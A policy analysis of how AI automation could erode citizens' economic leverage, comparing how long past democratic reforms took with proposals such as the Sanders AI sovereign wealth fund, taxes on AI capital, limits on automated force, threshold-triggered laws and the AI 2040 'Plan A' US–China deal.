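| AI projects that aim to run without people | Companies plan to replace staff before they do it | 22% of projects |
| Entry-level job adverts in industries that use a lot of AI | Cancelling a vacancy is easier than dismissing someone | Share of adverts 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average |
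| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs | Fewer vacancies affect new workers first | 19% shortfall |
| Employment of experienced workers in the same jobs | AI would have to replace judgement as well as routine work | No comparable gap |
| Labour force participation and the labour share | They average over the whole economy | 61.8% of adults and 49.6% of income |

Irwin and Brown report that the figure for job adverts hardly changed in the wider economy. Hiring of young people has already weakened where AI is common, though other causes could explain some of that. The next data to watch are on the employment of experienced workers. If their employment began to fall, and fell faster at companies that used AI, that would be much stronger evidence that the economy was starting to need people less. A similar fall among builders, drivers and warehouse staff would suggest that robots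 were replacing people in jobs that office workers might otherwise move into.

If a government replaced its soldiers and police with AI and robots while everyone else kept working, these series would not show the change, because the armed forces and police employ too few people for their loss to be noticeable in national employment figures. Recruitment targets and spending on autonomous weapons would show it sooner, if the government published them.

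## How long democracies take to reform, in the past and now

Labour-market data might give only a few years' warning that an economy was starting to need people less. Whether that would be enough time depends on how fast democracies can change their institutions. Past reforms have taken from two weeks to two centuries, though the range is partly due to differences in when the count starts.

### Seven reforms and their dates

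The dates below follow the laws themselves and the official records of the institutions involved.

| Reform | Start of the count | Law complete | Working in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voting rights in Britain | Parliament passes the first Reform Act, June 1832 | Women get the vote on the same terms as men, July 1928 (96 years) | First general election on those terms, May 1929 (97 years) |
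| US 26th Amendment: votes at 18 | Congress sends it to the states, 23 March 1971 | Enough states ratify it, 1 July 1971 (100 days) | First presidential election under it, November 1972 (20 months) |
| US 27th Amendment: timing of congressional pay rises | Congress sends it to the states, September 1789 | Enough states ratify it, May 1992 (202 years) | At once |
| US Social Security Act | President Roosevelt promises Congress a plan, June 1934 | Roosevelt signs the act, August 1935 (14 months) | First monthly pension, January 1940 (over 5½ years) |
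| Alaska Permanent Fund | The state sells its main oil leases, September 1969 | Voters amend the state constitution, November 1976 (7 years) | First dividend, June 1982 (nearly 13 years) |
| Norway's oil fund | Discovery of the Ekofisk field, late 1969 | Parliament creates the fund, June 1990 (over 20 years) | First deposit, May 1996 (over 26 years) |
| US pandemic relief law (CARES Act) | President Trump declares a national emergency, 13 March 2020 | Trump signs the law, 27 March 2020 (14 days) | First payments reach bank accounts, mid-April 2020 (about a month) |

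Neither amendment shows how long reform usually takes. The 26th Amendment's hundred days cover only ratification by the states. Members of Congress first proposed lowering the voting age to 18 in 1942, the year the government lowered the draft age to 18, so the whole reform took almost 29 years. For most of the other amendment's 202 years, hardly anyone remembered it. This was the 27th, which delays any congressional pay rise until after the next election. A Texas student named Gregory Watson began campaigning for it in 1982, and it became part of the constitution ten years later.

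Passing a law usually takes only a small part of the time a reform needs. Britain's Parliament passed the first Reform Act in 1832, about 15 months after the government introduced a bill in March 1831. Further acts followed in 1867, 1884, 1918 and 1928, at intervals of 10 to 35 years. In the United States, the president promised Social Security four years and eight months after the stock-market crash of October 1929. The law passed 14 months later, and the first monthly pension was paid almost four and a half years after that. The 14 months between the promise and the law were about a ninth of the time from the crash to the first pension.

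All seven reforms also succeeded, which makes democracies look faster than they are. In March 1972, a year after sending the 26th Amendment to the states, Congress sent them the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned discrimination by sex. It was still three states short of ratification when the deadline passed in 1982.

### What the fast reforms had in common

In an emergency, democracies recognize the problem almost immediately. Congress could plainly see in March 2020 that businesses had closed, and the Senate passed the relief law by 96 votes to none. Norway had no emergency to speed up its decision to save oil revenue. It found oil in 1969, but a government committee did not recommend a fund until 1983, and parliament took another seven years to create one. The fund then stayed empty for almost six years because the government had no surplus to put in it.

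Governments have usually changed their tax and welfare systems after the economy has changed. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, says governments introduced the welfare state, the modern income tax, estate and wealth taxes, and value added tax each in response to a major economic shift, "sometimes belatedly".

Even in an emergency, some parts of the pandemic law took effect faster than others. The tax authority already had bank details for millions of households, so it could send them money within weeks. The law also added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, but state offices had to pay it, many using decades-old software, and some claimants waited months. Social Security was slower still because the government had to build the system first. It registered tens of millions of workers using forms handed out at post offices, began collecting the payroll tax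 in 1937, and had to defend the law before the Supreme Court that year.

Agreement matters as much as urgency, and it is easiest to reach when nobody who could block a reform expects to lose from it. The 26th Amendment gave the vote to about 11 million young people, but neither party expected to lose power as a result, and the House of Representatives approved it by 401 votes to 19. There was also a practical reason to hurry, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that Congress could lower the voting age only for federal elections, so states faced the cost of keeping two lists of voters.

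Britain's early franchise reforms took power from people who could block them. The House of Lords rejected the 1831 reform bill but gave way the next year, after riots, when the king agreed to create enough new lords to outvote the bill's opponents. Such resistance is why reforms that redistribute power tend to be slower than those that only hand out money. The 26th Amendment, which lowered the US voting age to 18, is an exception because it transferred little power.

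In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the political economist Andrew Hall (2026) argues that the powerful have never simply handed down a major American social contract. Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while the populist senator Huey Long and a mass movement for old-age pensions were demanding something more radical. Hall notes that political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century. He also claims that no major modern American economic policy came before the disruption it was meant to address.

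Alaska is a partial counterexample. Its voters approved the Permanent Fund by about two to one in November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the pipeline to the coast. They had learned from a smaller windfall in 1969, when the state received $900 million for its oil leases and then spent nearly all of it within a few years. But Alaskans were dividing future income from land the state owned, so they took nothing from existing owners, whereas AI companies already have shareholders.

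Reforms that pass quickly may not last. The extra $600 a week ended after four months because Congress did not renew it. Alaska's constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's capital without voters' approval, but it doesn't protect the annual dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled a year later that the legislature decides how much to pay. A reform meant to survive citizens' loss of leverage would need constitutional protection like the capital's, which takes longer to win.

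By these standards, democracies could respond quickly if AI suddenly put millions of people out of work. Governments could probably send them money within weeks, as they did in 2020. They would probably respond more slowly to a gradual loss of citizens' leverage, because it would cause less alarm and protecting against it would mean taking power from companies or from the government itself.

### The AI laws passed so far

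The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law on AI and one of the slowest to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its strictest duties were not due to start until August 2026. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets welfare benefits.

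In July 2026, six days before that date, an amendment postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, which is between six and a half and just over seven years after the original proposal. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. The amendment took eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, while the original rules took more than three years to write.

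American states have moved faster, with narrower laws:

| State | Progress of the law | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
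| Illinois (SB 315) | Signed July 2026, takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's law took effect a year after it was introduced, or almost two years counting a stronger bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Democracies can therefore regulate AI in a year or two when a law mainly requires a few rich companies to publish documents and report accidents. The Paypers, a trade publication, described the New York law in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July.

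These laws deal with dangerous or unfair products. They don't stop a company's systems from replacing every worker in the country, or a government from replacing its police with machines. A partial exception is the European act's ban on police using live facial recognition in public places, which makes it harder to identify everyone at a protest. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it allows uses such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The act also doesn't cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where automation could do most to free a government from its dependence on people.

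### Public ownership of AI companies

The proposals that come closest to addressing the problem would give the public a share of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most far-reaching one, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, paid in shares. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders' AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them.

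The shares would go into a public fund. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would total $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per American, which would help people but not be enough to live on. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate, the fund would have to be worth about $84 trillion.

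The public would own half of each AI company, so it would bear half of any fall in the company's value, and its dividends would shrink. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

The votes attached to the shares matter more for citizens' leverage than the dividend does. A seven-member commission could use those votes to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The government would also get seats on the companies' boards, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI's Potential Wealth Boom*.

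This could give voters some control over AI while they still control the government. But it could also concentrate power, because a president whose party held the Senate might eventually fill the commission with allies and so influence both the state and its most important companies. Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy once governments collected the profits, which is a reason to worry. Sending the money straight to citizens, as Alaska does, would reduce that risk. At first, the fund's dividends would equal only about 7% of federal revenue, but they would matter more as the companies grew.

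American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the threshold would probably cover many firms besides the industry leaders, including makers of advanced robots, and that government directors would create perverse incentives. For instance, a government that earned money from AI companies might hesitate to restrict them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", according to The Next Web. The companies or their shareholders could also challenge the plan in court on constitutional grounds, which could delay it by years.

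The bill has made little progress. The Next Web reported that Sanders did not expect it to pass a Republican Congress and wanted to use it to influence the midterm elections. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Still, the idea has entered mainstream politics unusually quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* now sets out the options for lawmakers, including basic income and tax reform.

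Trump has shown interest too. He has spoken of making the public partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Prospect reports that he also planned to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

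A voluntary 5% stake would be much easier to agree on than a compulsory 50% stake, but it would do much less. For each trillion dollars of a company's value, the public would own $50 billion, or about $150 per person, and could not outvote the other shareholders. Sanders has dismissed an offer of 5% of profits as an attempt to buy off the public. Hall doubts that such offers can settle the matter, because the companies are proposing terms before the people affected have organised or decided what they want.

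### Taxes and basic income

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider how a government could keep raising money as wages become less important. The revenue from taxing work depends on workers' share of national income. If they receive 60% and the government takes 30% of that, it collects 18% of national income. If their share falls to 20%, the same rate brings in 6%, and even a 100% tax could bring in at most 20%.

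Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying first on consumption taxes, which reach people who live off their investments as well as those who live off wages. In their model, a consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as taking c/(1 + c) of everyone's wages and existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on purchases is equivalent to a 20% tax on both.

The base for that tax could shrink as well. If AI systems ran much of the economy and spent their earnings on more machines, human consumption would be small compared with total output. At that stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. A higher rate would raise more now but leave less capital to grow, a tradeoff they compare to harvesting a forest. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. At that rate, a tax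 on $50 trillion of AI-held capital would raise $2 trillion a year.

The order of these taxes matters because, according to Korinek and Lockwood, taxing computing power or robots too early would discourage useful investment. A tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, would do less harm if it applied only to consumers and not to companies that use AI to make something else.

This plan is politically weak because Korinek and Lockwood work out what a government should do if it wants to serve its citizens, and according to the argument about leverage, it might stop wanting to. If a tax on AI capital becomes necessary only after human work has lost its value, it would have to pass when voters were weakest.

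Their case for buying shares early is therefore more useful here. Public funds, voluntary promises by companies to share exceptional profits, and a grant of shares to every citizen would all work as insurance. If AI fell short of expectations, they would pay little, but wages would still support people. If AI replaced most workers, the shares would become valuable just as governments lost most of their revenue from wage taxes. A government would also find it harder to take away shares that citizens held in their own names than to stop a yearly payment, though a government that no longer feared its citizens could still confiscate the shares.

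None of these taxes on AI is close to becoming law in the United States. European countries already have a system for collecting the first stage, because they collect value added tax. The US has no federal equivalent, so it would have to create one or rely on state sales taxes.

The United States came close to adopting a form of basic income more than fifty years ago. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a guaranteed minimum income for families with children. The House passed the plan in April 1970, but the Senate never did, and it had failed by the end of 1972. The country still has no such income. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on AI companies, according to The Next Web. A basic income would keep people fed, but it would not by itself make the government depend on them.

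### Limits on automated force

Rules on armed machines get far less attention than cash payments to citizens, although soldiers and police who can refuse an order may be citizens' most important protection. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly to hold further consultations, and the secretary-general had asked for a binding agreement by 2026. At the end of 2025, after more than 11 years of talks, there was no treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would probably cover only war, not domestic policing.

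National rules on autonomous weapons are weaker than they look. A 2023 US Department of Defense directive required that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by these weapons. It didn't define "appropriate", and the department can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, so a president who wanted to automate the army could change it far more easily than a law.

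In a more hopeful example from local government, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted on 29 November 2022 to let the city's police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme situations, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. The change was quick because eleven people could make it, the police had no armed robots to give up, and no industry depended on the outcome. It would be slower for an army that had already replaced a third of its soldiers with robots. Limits on automated force are probably easiest to pass before anyone has automated much of it, but voters also have the least reason to ask for them then.

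### What voters want, and how badly

So far, voters aren't asking for much. Hall used AI coding agents to compile three years of AI bills from state legislatures. Most deal with immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. Democrats' bills on work mainly limit how employers monitor staff or use software to hire and fire them, while Republicans' focus on gathering data and planning for changes in the workforce. In May 2026, Hall found no state or federal bill that prepared for mass displacement. Sanders introduced his bill to do so a month later, and it is still an exception.

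Americans worry about AI, but few of them base their vote on it. Hall reports that it wasn't among voters' 20 most important issues, although in January it had been rising faster than any other. When Fox News asked people in April for the most important issue facing the country, at most 1% could have named AI. People in both parties support regulation when the question is broad, but they divide on more specific questions, with Democrats more willing to intervene in the economy.

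Poll results also depend on what pollsters ask. An essay in *The New Republic* finds that majorities in poll after poll are worried about AI and want more regulation. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a political science preprint, finds that many people fear losing their jobs to AI, yet most seem optimistic about its overall effect. Both can be true, because someone can expect AI to improve medicine and still worry about being laid off. The preprint notes that answers vary with age group and wording, and it suggests that opinion is unsettled partly because models give such different predictions of which jobs are at risk.

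The same preprint argues that AI's need for huge investment has concentrated capital and given the industry more reason to capture its regulators. It concludes that AI may strain democracy unless governments gradually introduce countermeasures. If this is right, delay could make reform harder, because its opponents may be richer and better organised by the time voters want it.

Experts' preferences differ from the public's mainly on the larger schemes. Karger and colleagues asked participants in their survey whether the United States should adopt each of six policies, whatever happened with AI. They also asked what each would do to the labour force participation rate by 2030:

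| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' median forecast of the effect on participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 points |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | None |
| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 44.6% | None |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
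| Tax on the electricity used by large AI computing sites | 30.5% | 55.2% | None |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 point |

Economists were almost evenly split on basic income, with 38.2% against it. Their main concerns were that it would discourage work and that the plan in the survey needed a 15% value added tax. These are good objections in an economy that needs workers, but they are much weaker if machines can do the work. Karger and colleagues did not ask whether respondents would change their minds in the rapid scenario.

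Retraining, the policy economists favour most, helps when displaced workers have other jobs to move to, but several economists doubted that it could keep pace if AI learned new jobs faster than people did. More Americans support retraining than any other policy on the list, so a legislature that followed public and expert opinion could spend its first years on a programme designed for milder job losses.

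None of the six would directly give citizens more power over AI companies or limit a government's use of automated force. The survey therefore measures people's views on protecting incomes much more than their views on protecting their political power.

Most economists didn't expect quick action either. Karger and colleagues asked how likely it was that each policy, or something similar, would be in place by the end of 2026. Economists' median answers ranged from 15% for the federal AI programme to under 1% for basic income and the job guarantee. Some participants thought rapid AI progress would eventually make basic income inevitable. Others implied that politicians would wait until AI had done more damage.

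Hall predicts a serious backlash once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and the public blames AI. In past elections, the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise could have changed the result in 2024. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and the link between unemployment and votes is based on ordinary recessions, not booms in which people lose their jobs.

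A two-point rise from November's rate of 4.0% would take unemployment to 6%, which is economists' median forecast for 2030 in the rapid scenario. So the public might only just have begun to demand reform by the time AI could do most work.

The New Republic's essay is more pessimistic about whether workers can make such a demand. It argues that steelworkers and mill workers could organise because they shared a workplace and an identity, whereas AI removes office jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group. Falling entry-level hiring makes this worse, because a profession that stops recruiting also stops gaining potential union members.

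Voters can act together without sharing a workplace. Hall cites research showing that people judge the economy partly by what happens to neighbours and others like them, so job losses can change the votes of far more people than are laid off. A parent whose daughter can't find a first job may vote differently even if their own job is safe. Voters might therefore form a majority for taxing AI even though a strike against it could be very hard to organise.

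AI could also help governments work faster. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall mentions a member of Congress who finds Claude invaluable for outlining legislation, and suggests that AI could help citizens follow what their representatives do. But drafting has rarely held up reforms. Hall also asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing.

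Another of Hall's suggestions would change the order of the stages by having legislators agree now on rules that take effect only if things go badly, such as requiring AI companies to share their profits once unemployment passes a set level. People who think AI will destroy few jobs would have little reason to object, because they would expect the rule never to apply. The difficult part is choosing the measurement. In November 2026, the American unemployment rate fell even though employers cut jobs, so it would have moved away from the trigger level. A trigger based on the labour share would give companies a strong incentive to argue in court that something other than AI had caused the share to fall.

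## Whether reform can finish in time, and proposals to gain time

Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work range from a few years to more than a century away, and past reforms have taken from two weeks to two centuries. Because both ranges are so wide, comparing a typical forecast with the length of a typical reform would hide most of the risk that reform will finish too late.

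### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the window for reform has a 25% chance of lasting 8 years, a 35% chance of lasting 20 and a 40% chance of lasting 50. Suppose also that reform has a 30% chance of taking 3 years, a 40% chance of taking 12 and a 30% chance of taking 30. The median window is then 20 years and the median reform takes 12, which seems to leave 8 years to spare.

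The chance that reform finishes in time is the sum, across all windows, of each window's probability multiplied by the chance that reform fits inside it. An 8-year window is long enough only for the 3-year reform. A 20-year window is also long enough for the 12-year reform, and a 50-year window is long enough for all three. This calculation assumes for now that the speed of automation has no effect on the speed of reform.

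| Window | Probability | Reform fits if it starts now | Contribution | Reform fits if it starts in ten years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 35% | 70% | 24.5% | 30% | 10.5% |
| 50 years | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | | 72% | | 50.5% |

Reform succeeds in only 72% of cases if the government starts now, even though there appears to be time to spare. If the government starts in ten years, the reforms finish in years 13, 22 and 40, and the chance of success falls to about 50%. Nearly two-thirds of that drop comes from the 12-year reform, which would then finish two years after the 20-year window closes.

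Waiting would also look safer than it is. If ten years pass and the economy still needs people, the government can rule out the 8-year window. If it starts reform then, it has a 67% chance of finishing in time, not much lower than the 72% it had at the start. But if it had started ten years earlier, its chance would now be 86%.

The result is sensitive to the chance of a short window. If that chance were 50% instead of 25%, and the other two chances shrank in proportion, reform would succeed in 58% of cases if it started now and in 34% if it started in ten years.

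### If fast automation changes the speed of reform

Sudden automation might provoke sudden reform, much as the pandemic produced a relief law in two weeks. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes the future. If an 8-year window raised the chance of a 3-year reform from 30% to 80% in the example, the overall chance of success would rise from 72% to 84.5%.

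Fast automation could also prevent reform. Alexander thinks even a competent government would struggle to respond if AI transformed the world within a year or two. If no reform could finish within an 8-year window, the overall chance would fall to 64.5%.

A stronger link between how long the window lasts and how long reform takes would matter more. Even if the overall probability of each window and each reform time stayed the same, the chance of success could range from 45% to 100%, depending on which reform times went with which windows. It would be 100% if 8-year windows always came with 3-year reforms and 30-year reforms happened only when the window lasted 50 years. It would be 45% if 8-year windows always came with slower reforms and most 20-year windows came with 30-year reforms.

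Fast automation would probably speed up some reforms and slow others. Mass unemployment would probably speed up cash payments, but it might not help pass limits on automated police, especially if the government feared unrest. Fast automation would also make AI companies richer, and so better able to resist a law that took power from them. A country could therefore have an income scheme within months of a crisis and still lack the reforms that would preserve its citizens' influence.

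### The evidence may come too late

David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, changing course is slow and expensive.

Each worker replaced by automation adds to the evidence that human work is becoming unnecessary, but also slightly reduces workers' leverage. If voters wait for overwhelming evidence, they may get it only when most of that leverage is gone.

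But evidence and leverage needn't change at the same rate. Losing one job in 20 could dominate an election, while the people in the other 19 jobs could still stop the economy. The dilemma is therefore mild if automation is gradual and voters react to early losses, but serious if machines go from doing a few jobs to most of them within an election cycle or two. It is also serious if soldiers, police and officials are automated, because that could remove a lot of leverage without putting many voters out of work.

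This is the main reason to act early. The public would also pay less for shares in AI companies if it bought them before the companies replaced most workers.

The main argument for waiting is that a government that acts early may choose the wrong rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei is writing about safety research, but legislators face a similar problem, as the late additions to the European Union's AI Act showed.

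The worked example shows how much better later rules would have to be to justify the delay. Suppose a reform designed now has a 60% chance of working once it is in place, and one designed in ten years has a 90% chance. Waiting is then slightly better, with an overall chance of success of 45% (50.5% × 90%), compared with 43% for starting now (72% × 60%). Starting now is better only if today's design is at least 70% as likely to work as the later one.

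A government can reduce this risk by passing rules that are easy to revise, but a later government could then repeal them just as easily. It would do better to entrench only the rules that are likely to stay useful, such as a rule that no single official may command all the police, which makes sense with or without robots. A tax rate on AI tokens, by contrast, could be obsolete in five years.

The other argument against early action is that AI may progress slowly, and the effort would then be wasted. The strength of this argument depends on the policy. Limits on automated force would do little harm if nobody ever built capable robot police, but a large new tax on AI could discourage useful investment for decades.

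Some organisations are looking for policies that would help whether change is slow or fast. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop at which 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations considered both scenarios for 2030. One of the more popular American proposals was to separate public services from employment by expanding Medicare and Social Security, in case there was no time to build new programmes. Expanding existing programmes would cut implementation time, which delayed the first Social Security pensions by more than four years.

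Another popular proposal was to extend collective bargaining to more workers, which would make their existing leverage easier to use. But many participants doubted that the proposals were big enough for fast change. Policies that suit both fast and slow change are often modest, because people who expect slow change have to find them worthwhile too.

### Laws that wait for a threshold

Hall's idea of a law that takes effect only when a measurement crosses a set level is a compromise between acting early and waiting. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity if the country faced a crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. The plan builds on a 2021 proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman to tax large companies partly in shares.

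Such a law moves most of the work to a time when voters still have leverage. Suppose a reform takes 12 years, nine to recognize the problem, agree on a response and enact it, and three to implement it. If the legislature does the first nine years' work in advance, only the three years of implementation remain once the measurement crosses the threshold.

At Partnership on AI's workshop, some groups proposed triggers for measures such as more generous unemployment insurance, while others replied that governments have only ever prepared for a crisis after an earlier one forced them to. However, American law has used such a trigger since 1970 to extend unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment passes a set level.

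A threshold set at the Great Depression's level might be too high. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933. Suppose the index measures the share of work for which employers no longer need people, that this share doubles every year, and that workers have lost most of their leverage when it reaches 80%. A threshold of 25% would then leave log₂(80/25) ≈ 1.7 years, which is too short for a reform that takes three years to implement. A threshold of 5% would leave four years, but an ordinary recession might also reach it.

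Opponents can also repeal the law before it takes effect. In 2010 Congress created a board to cut Medicare spending automatically if it grew too fast. Spending never crossed the threshold, the board never had any members, and Congress abolished it in 2018. Companies liable for an equity tax would have years to lobby for repeal, while the law's future beneficiaries might hardly know it existed.

Measurements from inside AI companies could give earlier warning than employment figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. A law could use AI's share of AI research as a trigger for preparing an income scheme, long before unemployment rose. But the company would produce the figures that determined its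 own obligations, so the law would need independent inspectors with access to its records. The law would also need a separate trigger for automated force, such as the number of armed robots a government owns.

### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

Governments could slow AI down instead of speeding up reform. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China described in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Six researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, wrote it. They recommend the deal but give something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

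A written scenario can show whether a plan is coherent and which steps require something governments have never done, but it can't show how likely its events are. In Plan A, the technical steps look much more feasible than the political ones.

The deal begins in the late 2020s with control over AI chips. Few companies can design advanced chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments can order both to supply only licensed buyers. Inspectors use sales records and electricity use to trace the chips already in circulation, and the authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of them. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors can monitor their use. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

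The two governments set a shared ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* summarises the other main rules: AI research is public, a trading scheme limits computing power, and each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction permits for new computers and robots and use the money to pay every citizen a dividend.

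| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China agree to the deal |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without the deal |
| 2033 | The dividend begins at $25,000 a person each year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million in today's purchasing power |
| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have paid work |
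| 2040 | Governments give AI final control over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

The deal delays superintelligence by ten years, but most people lose their jobs several years before it arrives. Suppose that without the deal, machines would have taken that many jobs by 2032. The deal would then give safety researchers ten more years, but the economy would need human labour for only four or five years longer.

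The plan restricts AI most tightly in dangerous areas such as AI research and lets companies use it widely elsewhere. It pauses AI progress at a level where AI can already do most office work. The pause is meant to let AI systems help solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. The plan does not aim to keep human workers indispensable.

They would instead replace the protection citizens get from being needed. Alexander explains that if a leader attempted a coup, the AI controlling the country's nuclear weapons would refuse to launch them, as a disobedient officer can now. But this protection starts only in 2040, when they expect to have solved alignment, and citizens lose most of their economic leverage by 2036 or 2037. For at least three years, citizens would have to rely on the treaty, elections and the goodwill of governments with a large supply of expert-level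 AI.

A democracy would have about five to eight years, between the deal and the mid-2030s, to pass other reforms. Plan A avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good decisions. It suggests that trustworthy AI forecasters could convince voters and politicians of which policies would work, which Alexander calls the "excuse" for the political will in the story.

Several critics question whether governments would adopt Plan A. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American leaders would see AI and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028. The reader also asked why a frightened government would not simply take over the AI companies, since voters might find that easier to understand. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought much of the scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress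 and tension with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo replied that it is still worth recommending the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

Governments have taken one small step in this direction. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two countries would need something like this hotline to run the larger deal, but it is far easier to agree on than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

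One critic, commenting under the AI Futures Project's post on Plan A, argued that somebody could discover a much more efficient learning algorithm that ran on modest hardware, which would make control over large data centres useless. The critic wanted to restrict the publication of AI research, the opposite of the plan's approach. Defenders answered that the plan does try to slow the discovery of new algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks.

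One contributor to the project preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let research continue. He thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. It might also preserve human leverage for longer than Plan A would, because companies can't replace millions of workers without the computers to run the software. But it would slow progress in medicine and everything else that uses AI.

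The plan could also go too slowly. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements often break down, and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might catch up after about a decade. Training also gets cheaper each year, so a dangerous system might eventually need only a few hidden computers. These risks limit how much extra time a deal could safely give a democracy.

Many forecasters expect far smaller job losses than those in the scenario. Metaculus users expect American employment to fall by about 4% by 2035. If they are right, a deal on this scale isn't needed to protect workers' leverage, though it might still be worth having for safety.

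### The British government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible situations in 2030 rather than recommending one path, so that British officials can test their policies against each situation.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | It beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses in certain sectors and roles |
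| Open Frontier | It beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | It matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt, with many new roles |
| Transformation Economy | It matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |
| Take-Off | It beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses |

The same technology could lead to Augmented Growth, where people stay involved in most tasks, or to Transformation Economy, where AI does most tasks without them. A government that tracked only what AI can do would not know which one it was heading for.

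In Transformation Economy, most of the profits also go abroad. That would be a serious problem for a British version of the Sanders plan, because Parliament can't take shares in an American company as easily as Congress can. Britain could tax the company's British sales but would have little say over how the company behaved.

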